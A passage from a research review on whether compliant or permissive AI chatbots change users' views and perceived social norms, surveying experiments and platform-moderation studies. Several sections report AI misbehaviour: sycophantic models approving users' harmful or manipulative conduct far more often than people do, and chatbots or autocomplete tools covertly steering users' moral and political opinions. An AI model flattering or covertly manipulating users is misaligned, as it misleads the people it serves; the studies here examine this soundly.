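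But participants rated a selective AI's answers no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused, whether the selective AI refused rarely or often. Users who don't take selectivity as a sign of accuracy may not take it as a sign of social approval either. In that case, the student would learn less about other people from their surprise at getting the ten jokes than the worked example implies.

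The result is open to doubt because half of the answers were false by design, so the selective AI was no more reliable. The AI also refused because of missing or conflicting information, which doesn't draw attention to a social rule. An ethical refusal might make users think about other people's standards in a way these refusals did not.

### The same act by a person and by a machine

A user who thinks different rules apply to machines can also notice exactly where a chatbot's limits are and still learn nothing about what people find acceptable. Dictionaries print slurs, but readers don't generally take that as permission to use them. Someone who sees a chatbot as a similar reference tool may not take its offensive jokes as permission to tell them.

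In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) tested whether people judge an act differently when a language model performs it on someone's behalf. They used the Krupka-Weber task, which pays participants for matching other people's ratings of an act. The scale runs from −1 to 1, with neighbouring answers two thirds of a point apart.

In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate each of the 11 whole-pound splits of £10 was in the dictator game. Some read that a person had chosen the split, and others that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Both groups rated an even split as the most appropriate. But eight of the 11 splits were rated less appropriate when the model had chosen them, including the even split and every split that favoured the person it was acting for. The gap was largest, at 0.21,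 when the recipient got £4, and it disappeared when the recipient got £8 or more.

The second experiment, with 1,505 people in the US, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Participants rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer. Some read that both players were people, some that a model made the offer on a person's behalf, and some that a model decided on a person's behalf whether to accept it.

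Participants thought it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer than for a person. They thought it more appropriate, by 0.12 to 0.17, to reject a generous offer (£6 or more in the terms of the first experiment) when it came from a model than when it came from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such an offer seems unfair to the person the model is supposed to represent. For offers below an even split, there was no clear difference between those from a model and those from a person.

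Both samples were large and representative, so the differences are probably real, but the largest is less than a third of the distance between neighbouring answers. People seem to apply the same basic rule to the machine, but somewhat more strictly.

People's acceptance of rejections by a model seems to contradict the Arena votes. One possible explanation is that people don't mind a machine enforcing a rule against somebody else, but dislike it when the rule is enforced against them. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) also found that people accept machines as enforcers more than as judges. In one of its experiments, with 302 participants, preference for AI was 46.9 for ensuring compliance with moral rules and 34.5 for making moral decisions. In the compliance group, 35% mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% in the decision-making group.

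*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which people blamed machines less than humans for immoral decisions, and felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. These results differ from those of the games but are compatible with them, since someone can think an act is especially inappropriate for a machine and still not blame the machine for it. They may instead blame the person who delegated the act. If so, the student can't count on friends to excuse a slur because a chatbot wrote it.

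### How separate standards would block the signal

Suppose that the user in the earlier worked example thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot's maker follows a separate rule for machines. Under that rule, the model complies with probability 0.6 whatever the user's peers accept. Otherwise it complies with probability 0.8 if most peers accept the content and 0.4 if few do, as before. The overall probabilities are then

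P(compliance | H) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7

P(compliance | L) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5

When the model complies, the user's estimate of how many peers accept the content rises from 40% to about 43%, instead of 47%. A user who needs to expect at least 45% acceptance would now hold back. If the user were certain that a separate rule applied, the estimate would stay at 40%.

This calculation assumes that the rule for machines is unrelated to the rule for people. If users think the same rule applies to both but more strictly to machines, compliance could be a stronger signal. Someone who expects a company's chatbot to be more polite than their friends may conclude that if even the chatbot writes such jokes, friends have little reason to object. That person would learn little from a refusal, because they would expect a chatbot to refuse things that friends often say. If users think the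 rule is looser for machines, refusals are more informative than compliance, as with the very permissive model in the earlier example.

The games suggest that people hold machines to a stricter standard than humans, but they concern money. A model that divides £10 directly affects another person, while a joke a chatbot writes for one reader affects nobody else until that reader shares it. People could easily be stricter with machines than with humans about money but more relaxed about jokes. Researchers could test this by having participants rate the same slur joke from a friend, from a chatbot, and from a friend who got it from a chatbot.

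### From rules for machines to rules for people

Even if people apply different rules to machines, they may be unable to keep those rules separate when people and machines act together. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and a bot in a group that played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Players therefore got back only 0.375 tokens for each token they contributed, so selfish players would contribute nothing, although everyone would gain if all four contributed everything.

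Some groups were told that the fourth player was an AI, and others that it was a person. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Afterwards, participants rated how appropriate different contributions were, and estimated what others had contributed and what others thought people should contribute. These questions measured the norms participants perceived among players, not only their opinions of the AI.

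The label made no detectable difference to any of these beliefs. Average contributions in the two conditions differed by 0.4 tokens, and the results from 236 participants ruled out a difference of more than five. Contributions also looked similar whichever strategy the bot followed, so an AI that never contributed didn't visibly undermine cooperation.

However, participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the AI had done. Mutzner and colleagues regard this as a limit on their result, since people might treat an AI differently if they could identify its actions. It also makes the experiment relevant to social media, where someone may know that a feed contains some AI posts but not which ones. That person can't discount the AI posts and may respond to the feed's overall tone. Judging AI and people by separate standards would then do little to prevent a false impression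 of what people accept, though it could help much more in a private chat with a labelled chatbot.

In an experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, participants found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI after five days of conversations with a chatbot. A chatbot that remembered personal details had no more effect on this view than one that didn't. But the experiment had no comparison group without AI. The change also concerned only what people may tell a machine, and a person can become comfortable confiding in a chatbot without becoming more willing to hear the same confidences from a colleague.

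In their donation experiment, Feng and colleagues did ask participants about perceived norms, but only those of a group of AI agents. None of the agents refused a request, and there was no comparison group without agents, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a refusal would affect people's beliefs about their friends' norms.

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have measured users' beliefs about other people after a chatbot refused or complied with a request for contested content. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* classified how models word their refusals but left the effects of those refusals on users to future studies. Zheng and colleagues had participants rate randomly assigned replies, and a similar experiment could fill the gap by also asking how many of the participant's friends would find it acceptable to share what the chatbot wrote. It would need more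 contested requests, because few people's friends would object to an explanation of how vaccines work.

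## Studies of whether AI changes people's own views, words and conduct

A chatbot could also change the student with the group chat in ways that don't involve classmates. It could argue the student out of an objection to slurs (persuasion), accustom the student to a conversation partner who never objects (habit), or supply phrases that the student later repeats (imitation). Researchers have studied all three far more than they have studied what users come to believe about other people. If AI changed enough people in any of these ways, a norm could still move without the second link of the chain, the inference about others.

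### Moral judgments after a five-minute chat

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an experiment with 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. They rated eight minor wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The scenarios included a teammate who passes the ball only to his friends and a very drunk woman who kisses several strangers on a city bus.

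After rating a scenario, each participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. In four of the eight chats, the chatbot discussed the scenario, with secret instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below it. In the other four, it discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated everything again.

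| Type of chat | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both shifts immediately after the chat were statistically significant. The paper's abstract says the effect grew over the next two weeks, but the additional change in both directions was well within the range expected by chance.

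The cause of the shifts is also unclear. The chatbot always argued for a rating nearer the middle of the scale, so nobody with a high rating heard arguments for a higher one. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same case again, and five minutes of thinking about a case might moderate a judgment whichever way the chatbot argued.

Teng and colleagues, who ran the experiment, checked whether ratings would drift on their own. Ratings in the neutral condition didn't change over five minutes, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. But high ratings in that condition fell over the two weeks, so some of the lasting leniency may have nothing to do with the chatbot. The check also can't rule out that thinking about the scenario changed people's ratings, because participants in the neutral condition spent their five minutes discussing cats and dogs. A chatbot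 that discussed the scenario without taking a side would have been a better comparison.

Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and the chatbot had little effect on these ratings. Arguments for leniency made no significant difference at any point, while arguments for strictness raised the ratings significantly only at the two-week follow-up. A combined measure of both directions showed a small shift straight after the chat, which had disappeared by the follow-up. Norms depend partly on people's willingness to punish those who break them, and participants who came to see an act as less immoral had not clearly become more willing to let it go unpunished.

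If the chatbot caused the shifts, it did so by persuasion. The researchers told it to change people's minds, and they didn't ask participants what other people would think of the woman on the bus. They cite earlier research in which people's conformity to others' opinions faded within about three days, and suggest that AI persuasion may last longer. If an effect based on norm signalling faded as fast as that conformity did, it would persist only if people kept seeing a permissive model's outputs.

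### Advice with and without reasons

A permissive model usually produces content without arguing for it, so it matters whether people respond to a verdict given without arguments. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this with everyday dilemmas in three experiments led from the University of Kent. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who would pay $300.

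In the third experiment, 663 people in the UK marked what they thought the person should do on a 100-point slider between the selfish option and the generous one. They then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI on other problems, read its recommendation to take the selfish option, and answered the dilemma again. One group read the recommendation with sensible reasons, another with only a restatement of the dilemma, and the third with absurd reasons, including a claim that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated at a low price.

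The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding sensible reasons made no significant difference. The absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way, a result the researchers had not predicted and treat with caution. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong.

The source of the advice mattered little. In the first experiment, with 189 people, those who read selfish advice gave answers at least 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice, whether they thought ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate had written it. In the second, with 490 people, AdviceAI first gave half of them ridiculous answers to their own questions, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of a project. These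 participants trusted AdviceAI much less, but its later recommendation influenced them about as much as it influenced the other participants.

Participants in these experiments deferred to the AI's recommendation without being given arguments for it. They might have taken the recommendation as a sign of what most people would think, but the researchers didn't ask about that. The second experiment makes this explanation less likely, because participants who used AdviceAI as evidence about other people should have paid less attention to it after seeing it produce nonsense.

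AdviceAI also told participants what to do, whereas a chatbot that writes ten slur jokes on request hasn't told the student to post them. The results apply more directly if the student asks whether posting them would be all right and the chatbot says yes.

### Agreement with the user

In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, by comparing how eleven models and human respondents judged things that users said they had done. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models approved about 50% more often than the people did, even when users described manipulative or harmful behaviour. For example, if people approved of 40 out of 100 actions, the models would approve of about 60.

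The Decoder gives an example from the paper in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit said the lack of bins was deliberate, because visitors were expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o instead praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

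GPT-4o's answer would have misled anyone who took it as a guide to what other people think. The Reddit reply stated the rule, and its votes showed that many readers agreed. Reddit voters aren't a random sample of the public, so the example can't show how most people would judge the case. But the comparison across eleven models suggests that chatbots often make conduct seem more acceptable than people find it.

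Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such agreement affects users. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. A single reply was enough to have this effect. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and rated its replies more highly, much as Chatbot Arena users preferred models that did what they asked.

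The change in conviction shows persuasion about one particular act. Participants could have kept the same rules and become surer that they hadn't broken them, so their answers don't show that they thought other people had become more tolerant. They also reported intentions to apologize rather than actual apologies.

Fewer apologies could still weaken a norm, because everyone who hears an apology is reminded that the rule applies. Suppose the student posts a slur, a member leaves the chat, and the student asks a chatbot whether the joke was wrong. The chatbot replies that the student meant well, so the student doesn't apologise. The remaining members see only that someone used a slur and didn't apologise, and some may conclude that slurs are now acceptable there. No experiment has tested this sequence.

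### Writing with a biased assistant

AI can also influence people who never ask for its opinion, by suggesting how to finish their sentences. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues had 2,582 people write short essays on public issues, some with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set to favour one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from an essay on the legality of the death penalty. When the participant typed "In my view", the tool suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

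*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Afterwards, those who had used an AI autocomplete tool were nearly half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position its suggestions supported than those who had written without help. The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier and found that users of the tool had moved from those opinions, while people who wrote without it had not.

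Another group in the first experiment read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. Their opinions shifted less, so some of the effect seems to come from writing alongside the tool. But opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of the tool's users who accepted none of its suggestions. These users chose to reject the suggestions, so they may have differed from other participants to begin with. Still, the result suggests that seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift opinions.

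Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, work out what they think from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to remember. None of these explanations requires a belief about other people.

The experiments also provide some indirect evidence against norm signalling. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. If participants had shifted because they took the suggestions as evidence of public opinion, learning that the tool favoured one side should have weakened the effect. This doesn't rule signalling out, because people may fail to apply a warning they have read. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

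Biased suggestions could still affect what people who read the essays believe about others. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that argued for one side. The assistant changed both the writers' own opinions and the opinions in their posts, which 500 independent judges evaluated.

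AI suggestions can also change which topics people write about. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), an assistant whose suggestions favored social media mentioned global connections and news more often, while a critical one mentioned addiction, bullying and loneliness more often. Across 1,290 writing sessions, the topics of the finished texts shifted too.

Anyone reading many such posts would see a distorted sample of opinion, even though a real person had written and approved each one. Readers would have little reason to discount the posts as AI output, so the assistant could change what they think other people believe, even if they never used it themselves. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies how AI help changes the way readers perceive writers and their opinions.

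For contested content, an AI assistant would make a group chat seem more polite than its members really are if it softened every message, and cruder if it suggested crude punchlines.

### Habits carried over to people

Gu and colleagues focus more on manners than on opinions. According to an older theory, people treat computers as social actors and are polite to them out of habit. Gu and colleagues propose that habits formed with chatbots also carry over to people, which they call "norm leakage". In their account, users find that a chatbot responds just as well to a curt command as to a polite request, and that it never takes offence or expects anything in return. They get used to giving orders, then start to treat people in the same way. Sycophancy would strengthen the habit, because the chatbot rewards blunt or self-serving requests with agreement.

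The name is slightly misleading, because in this account a habit leaks, not a norm in Bicchieri's sense. A person who becomes curt with colleagues after a year of giving orders to a chatbot may still know that colleagues dislike it. But if enough people acted this way, others would see more curtness and might come to regard it as normal.

Gu and colleagues expect more carry-over when talking to the AI feels like talking to a person. This resembles Bicchieri's conjecture that people match new situations to ones they remember. Gu and colleagues cite four sets of experiments.

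In the first, by Tey and colleagues, 1,261 people interacted with GPT-4. The researchers told some of them that it was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. Those who thought they were dealing with an AI used more demanding language and showed less positive emotion. Afterwards, they judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by 0.24 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the AI group was harsher than about 59% of the other group, where 50% would mean no difference.

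The effect appeared whether participants gave their judgments in public or in private. A habit or a change in mood would explain this better than a changed belief about what others accept, because in Pittsburgh such a belief affected only public behaviour. But comparing an AI with Alex, a supposed person, can't show whether the AI made people harsher or Alex made them kinder.

Harrell and Traeger studied cooperation in economic games with 4,171 participants, who made more than 83,000 decisions. People who had played with uncooperative bots cooperated less with human partners afterwards. Bicchieri's account would explain this as a loss of trust, since a player who has just been let down may expect the next partner to let them down too. Gu and colleagues instead report that contact with bots reduced people's concern for others and their tendency to take another person's perspective, and that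 these changes statistically accounted for the drop in cooperation.

In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, the bot that never contributed did no such visible harm, but participants couldn't tell what it had done. An AI's failure to cooperate may do more damage when people know about it.

Zhang and colleagues found that after an AI had treated people unfairly, they were less willing to punish a human wrongdoer who had no part in it, even in a different setting. The paper's title calls this "AI-induced indifference". People may have cared less about unfairness, or they may have concluded that it was common and not worth punishing. Only the second explanation would involve a changed belief about others. Either way, the result bears on the enforcement of norms, which is the last step in the chain.

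Kim and McGill found that when artificial agents display social and emotional abilities, observers come to see people as more like machines (assimilation). People then seem less human, and observers become more tolerant of their mistreatment. This is the clearest case among the four of a changed belief about other people, but the belief is about what people are like, and the hypothesis requires a changed belief about what they do or approve of. The finding could still matter for sexual images made without consent, because someone who sees a classmate as less than fully human may care less about how the pictures affect them.

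None of these experiments tested a permissive model. In the experiments by Harrell and Traeger and by Zhang and colleagues, the AIs did harm by treating participants badly, whereas a permissive chatbot does what the user wants. The idea of norm leakage implies that obliging AIs will do harm too, but Gu and colleagues say researchers have yet to test whether highly compliant systems produce stronger effects. Researchers could test this by having people spend a week with either a chatbot that obeys rude commands or one that calmly objects to them, and then observing how they treat a stranger.

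The experiments also mostly measured the immediate effects of contact with an AI. Gu and colleagues cite one four-week study in which heavier users of AI reported socialising less with real people, but the study had no comparison group without AI, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Using chatbots could also build good habits. Some people may practise patience with a chatbot, and one that is always polite may encourage politeness.

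### Words that spread and then go out of favour

The best evidence that AI has changed behaviour outside the laboratory concerns vocabulary. ChatGPT uses certain words, such as "delve", much more than people do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that these words abruptly became more common in spontaneous human speech within two years of ChatGPT's release. Speech is better evidence than writing because ChatGPT may have produced the writing itself.

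The figures on speech come from Yakura and colleagues. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (Han, 2026) describes their work in more detail. The stronger ChatGPT's tendency to choose a word, the more the word's use in speech tended to rise. This evidence is observational, so something else could have made the same words popular. But Yakura and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment, in which people who encountered a word in a conversation with an AI were more likely to use it after the conversation ended. This shows imitation, at least in the short term. A person can pick up a word without noticing, and without any belief about who else uses it.

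Han argues that a word's spread can also turn people against it. Listeners may start to recognise it as typical of AI and find it formulaic or insincere, and speakers may then avoid it. "Delve" seems to have followed this course. Its use rose after ChatGPT's release and then fell in several categories of podcast. But later versions of the model also used the word less, at about the time the public learned to associate it with AI, so the fall could reflect embarrassment or less exposure to the word. Several well-known ChatGPT words also became rarer in academic writing after early 2024, though authors may just have edited them out of text that AI helped to write.

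If embarrassment partly explains the decline, then the decline, unlike the rise, depends on people's beliefs about others. Someone who avoids "delve" because colleagues would think a machine had written the sentence is responding to what those colleagues approve of. If that person would use the word among people who didn't mind, the avoidance is conditional in the way Bicchieri's definition requires.

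Something similar could happen to content from permissive models. If chatbots' slur jokes have a recognisable style, members of the group chat may start calling them lazy, and the student may stop posting them. The chat would then contain fewer slurs, even though its members objected to slurs no more than before and might still laugh at a slur joke a friend had made up. Han also warns that shared vocabulary doesn't prove shared opinions, so the spread of a chatbot's phrases wouldn't show that its users had become more permissive.

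To separate embarrassment from reduced exposure, Han proposes comparing words that models overuse equally but that the public associates with AI to different degrees. If embarrassment matters, use of the more recognisable words should level off or decline sooner. Researchers could compare styles of joke in the same way if they also asked people why they had stopped telling them.

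## Field evidence from rule changes and content filtering

Counts of words like "delve" measure what people copy, but they don't measure what people think others accept. Outside the laboratory, the best evidence on perceived acceptance comes from cases where an institution changed a rule for millions of people at once. OpenAI's announcement of adult mode was one such case, but nobody appears to have surveyed the public before and after it about how widely people accept erotica. Researchers did ask that kind of question around a much weightier decision, on same-sex marriage.

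### Two Supreme Court rulings

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples have a right to marry. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the ruling. They measured people's own attitudes to same-sex marriage and how much support they thought it had among Americans. Perceived support jumped just after the ruling, as did the expectation that support would keep growing, but personal attitudes didn't change. The jump appeared regardless of people's politics and was still there weeks later, according to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017).

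The ruling applied to the whole country, so the survey had no comparison group, and the evidence for cause and effect is the timing of the jump. A second data set, which compared different people instead of following the same ones, showed the same pattern, so repeated questioning doesn't explain the jump.

Before the ruling, the researchers had also run an experiment with 1,673 people, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*. One group read an invented expert opinion that a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage was very likely, and the other read that it was very unlikely. People who expected a favourable ruling gave higher estimates of public support for same-sex marriage and, unlike the people in the survey, were also more favourable towards it themselves.

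One possible reason for the difference is that the experiment compared good news with bad, while the survey compared people before and after good news. Some of the experiment's gap in attitudes may have come from participants who expected the Court to rule against same-sex marriage. Tankard suggests that attitudes stayed stable in the survey because personal opinions are tied to other views, such as religious ones, much more than estimates of public opinion are.

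Attitudes may also follow more slowly than a five-month survey can detect. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study in which anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had passed their own legislation. But states that were already becoming more tolerant were probably quicker to legislate, so the laws may have been partly a result of the change in attitudes.

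There are good reasons to expect an AI company's decisions to affect perceived norms less than a court's. According to Princeton University, people see a trusted institution like the Supreme Court as representing society, so they take its decisions as a sign of where the public stands and where it is heading. An AI company represents its owners and, at most, its customers. In Constantino and colleagues' experiment, a statement from businesses did not change beliefs about the public. A Supreme Court ruling also leads the news, so everyone who hears about it knows that others have too.

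A later ruling casts doubt on whether the Court's authority was the cause. In June 2022 the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson*, a decision that most Americans opposed. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023) surveyed a panel before a draft of the opinion leaked, after the leak, and after the official release. People changed their views on whether abortion was constitutionally legal, so the news had reached them. Their personal opinions on abortion did not respond directly to the ruling. But they came to think that more Americans supported abortion, the opposite of what the decision would have suggested.

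Clark and colleagues argue that heavy coverage of the opposition caused this. Members of the research team report in *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* (Behavioral Scientist) that the shift after the leak was half as large as the one after the marriage ruling. They suggest that people may learn more from the visible public reaction than from the decision itself. The reaction in 2015 supported the ruling, with crowds celebrating and the White House lit in rainbow colours. In 2022 protesters opposed the decision, and beliefs shifted towards the protesters' position.

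If this also holds for AI, an announcement like OpenAI's about adult mode could weaken or strengthen a norm, depending on who reacts and how loudly.

### Reddit's bans

Social media companies' rules resemble AI companies' rules more closely than court rulings do, but researchers have mostly counted what people posted after a rule change, without asking people what they thought others would accept. The study with the best comparison group looked at Reddit, a site divided into forums that users run. In 2015, Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed fat people and had over 150,000 subscribers, and r/CoonTown, a violently racist forum with over 20,000.

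*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) matched each active member of the two forums with a user who had never posted there. The matched users came from other forums that the members also visited, and had similar account ages, scores and numbers of posts.

| After the ban | r/fatpeoplehate members | Their matches | r/CoonTown members | Their matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
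| Stopped posting | 21.2% | 10.5% | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Deleted their account | 12.0% | 11.2% | 21.3% | 13.4% |

Members who stayed posted about as much as their matches did, but used far fewer hateful words than before the bans. They had previously used such words more often than their matches, and this gap shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. On a longer list of words that the researchers had not checked by hand, it shrank by 82% and 59%.

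Much of the fall may reflect the loss of a place to use those words. The counts covered everything members had posted on Reddit that year, and the word lists came from the banned forums' vocabulary. Someone who had mocked fat people in r/fatpeoplehate and discussed video games elsewhere would show a large drop just by posting about games instead. So would a member who switched to insults that weren't on the list.

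The members' behavior in other forums is more informative about norms. The researchers found 1,201 forums in which former r/fatpeoplehate members had at least doubled their posting, and 275 for r/CoonTown. Neither the newcomers nor the existing users in those forums used significantly more hateful words because of the ban. The newcomers had apparently followed one rule among people who shared their contempt and another among people who might not, as Bicchieri's conditional preference would predict. But fear of punishment could explain this equally well, since Reddit had just shown that it would close forums and the new forums had their own moderators.

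None of this shows that members' opinions changed, and some of them may have taken their old habits to other sites. A ban can make a site's content milder just by changing who stays. A large experiment in India raises the same concern. It replaced users' personalised feeds with randomly chosen content, and the average user then spent 35% less time on the platform. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) warns that such policies may drive problematic users away from one platform and cause harm on others.

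### Looser rules at Twitter and Meta

Permissive models loosen a limit on content, unlike Reddit, which tightened one. Elon Musk promised lighter moderation before he bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, well before the controversy over Grok's images. Most of Twitter's staff soon left, including many who worked on safety.

For *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) sampled English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023. They searched for slurs and used software to discard posts that were probably not hateful. Their weekly estimate of hateful posts rose by about 50%, from 2,179 before Musk bought the site to 3,246 after. Posts containing ordinary English words rose by only 8%, so the increase wasn't due to a busier site. Posts with a transphobic slur more than tripled, even with the week that had the most such posts left out. The researchers excluded that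 week so that outside events, such as the April 2023 boycott of Bud Light for advertising with a transgender woman, wouldn't skew the figure.

Hateful posts started increasing shortly before Musk took over, which is hard to explain by a change in rules. Hickey and colleagues therefore don't attribute the rise to any policy, and suggest that users may have anticipated what was coming. This would fit the hypothesis about norms well, since people would have changed what they posted because they expected others to tolerate more. But it's a guess, and many users were leaving for rival sites at the time. If those who objected to hate speech were the most likely to leave, the remaining users' posts would be more hateful on average even if nobody had changed what they posted.

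*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) reports that people who posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022 used about four times as much hate speech immediately after Musk bought Twitter. Their use then fell, though it often remained above the highest levels of the month before. Some of them may have been celebrating or testing the new owner's limits, which they could do without believing that most people approve.

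In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, loosened its rules on hateful conduct and cut back its automatic search for violations. Researchers collected nearly 8 million comments on Facebook posts by US lawmakers from the six months before the change and the six months after. An AI system identified comments that probably broke Meta's current rules, according to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*.

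| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |

Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* adds that direct threats against President Trump rose from 800 to 1,900. Politics could account for part of the increase, because a new administration took office in the same month as the rule change and lawmakers' pages attract angry people. A comparison with the same lawmakers' pages on a site that hadn't changed its rules would have helped separate the effect of politics from that of the rule change.

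A more basic problem with using the counts as evidence about norms is that researchers can collect only comments that are still online, and Meta was removing more comments before January 2025. Suppose users write 10,000 hateful comments in each period, and Meta deletes 80% of them in the first and 20% in the second. The count then rises from 2,000 to 8,000, so a fourfold increase could come entirely from weaker enforcement. People reading the page would still see four times as much hate speech, and some might conclude that it had become acceptable.

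Meta's own figures show much less change. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) described the prevalence of violating content (the estimated share of what users see that breaks the rules) as largely unchanged for most problem areas. But violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out, and bullying rose slightly too. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) still described prevalence as consistent.

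But a company that permits more will find fewer violations in the same content. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, raises this objection to Meta's figures and argues that even when the reported rise is small, the actual rise may be larger. The lawmakers' pages are also a tiny and unusually heated part of Facebook, so hate speech could quadruple there without noticeably changing the figure for the whole platform. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta is starting to use AI to measure prevalence, so later figures may be hard to compare with these.

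Both cases establish fairly well that readers saw more hateful posts, at least in some places. Finding out whether readers also came to think such posts were acceptable would have required asking them.

### Brazil after Bolsonaro's election

Brazil's 2018 presidential election offers a cleaner test because it gave people news about others' opinions without a change in platform rules. Jair Bolsonaro, known for insulting gay people and women, won 46% of the first-round vote, when polls had predicted about 35%. For *Hate in the Tropics* (2026), Marino-Fages and Martínez-Pozo analysed 37.6 million Brazilian tweets from July 2017 to December 2019. The share that a language model classified as hateful rose from 8% in the year before the campaign to 9% in 2019, an increase of roughly 3,000 tweets a day.

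A national rise could have many causes, so the researchers compared municipalities. Hateful tweets were more common where Bolsonaro was popular, but they increased more where he was less popular. People there were more likely to have underestimated how many Brazilians supported him, so the result surprised them more. Before the election, the two groups of municipalities had followed parallel trends.

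The difference is small. In a city that produces as many tweets as Rio de Janeiro, about 32,000 on a weekday, support for Bolsonaro lower by ten percentage points would imply 40 to 50 more hateful tweets a day. But several details fit a change in perceived norms better than a general rise in anger:

- The places with less support for Bolsonaro saw a larger increase in the number of people who posted hate for the first time.
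- The extra increase concerned homophobic and sexist tweets. Insults and political abuse showed no reliable difference of this kind.
- The share of users posting hate grew by 10.1% among accounts with men's names and 6.1% among those with women's names, but only 3.3% among accounts whose names revealed neither.

The last of these is especially informative because people who tweet under a recognisable name have more to lose from others' disapproval than pseudonymous users do. They therefore have more reason to hold back, and should respond most when they expect less disapproval. In Pittsburgh, too, news of a politician's local popularity changed what people did in public but not in private.

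Marino-Fages and Martínez-Pozo did not measure what Brazilians believed about one another, so they could only infer that norms had changed. Some of their evidence is also statistically weak. When they repeated the analysis with false election dates, the main result stood out from the results for those dates (P = 0.042), but the result for homophobic tweets stood out less clearly (P = 0.125).

In survey data from 2017, people in municipalities that later favoured Bolsonaro expressed more homophobia than people elsewhere. By 2019 that link had disappeared. The researchers consider this consistent with a changed norm. It would be if people had only become franker with interviewers, but some people's personal attitudes may also have changed.

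### Filtering what neighbours see

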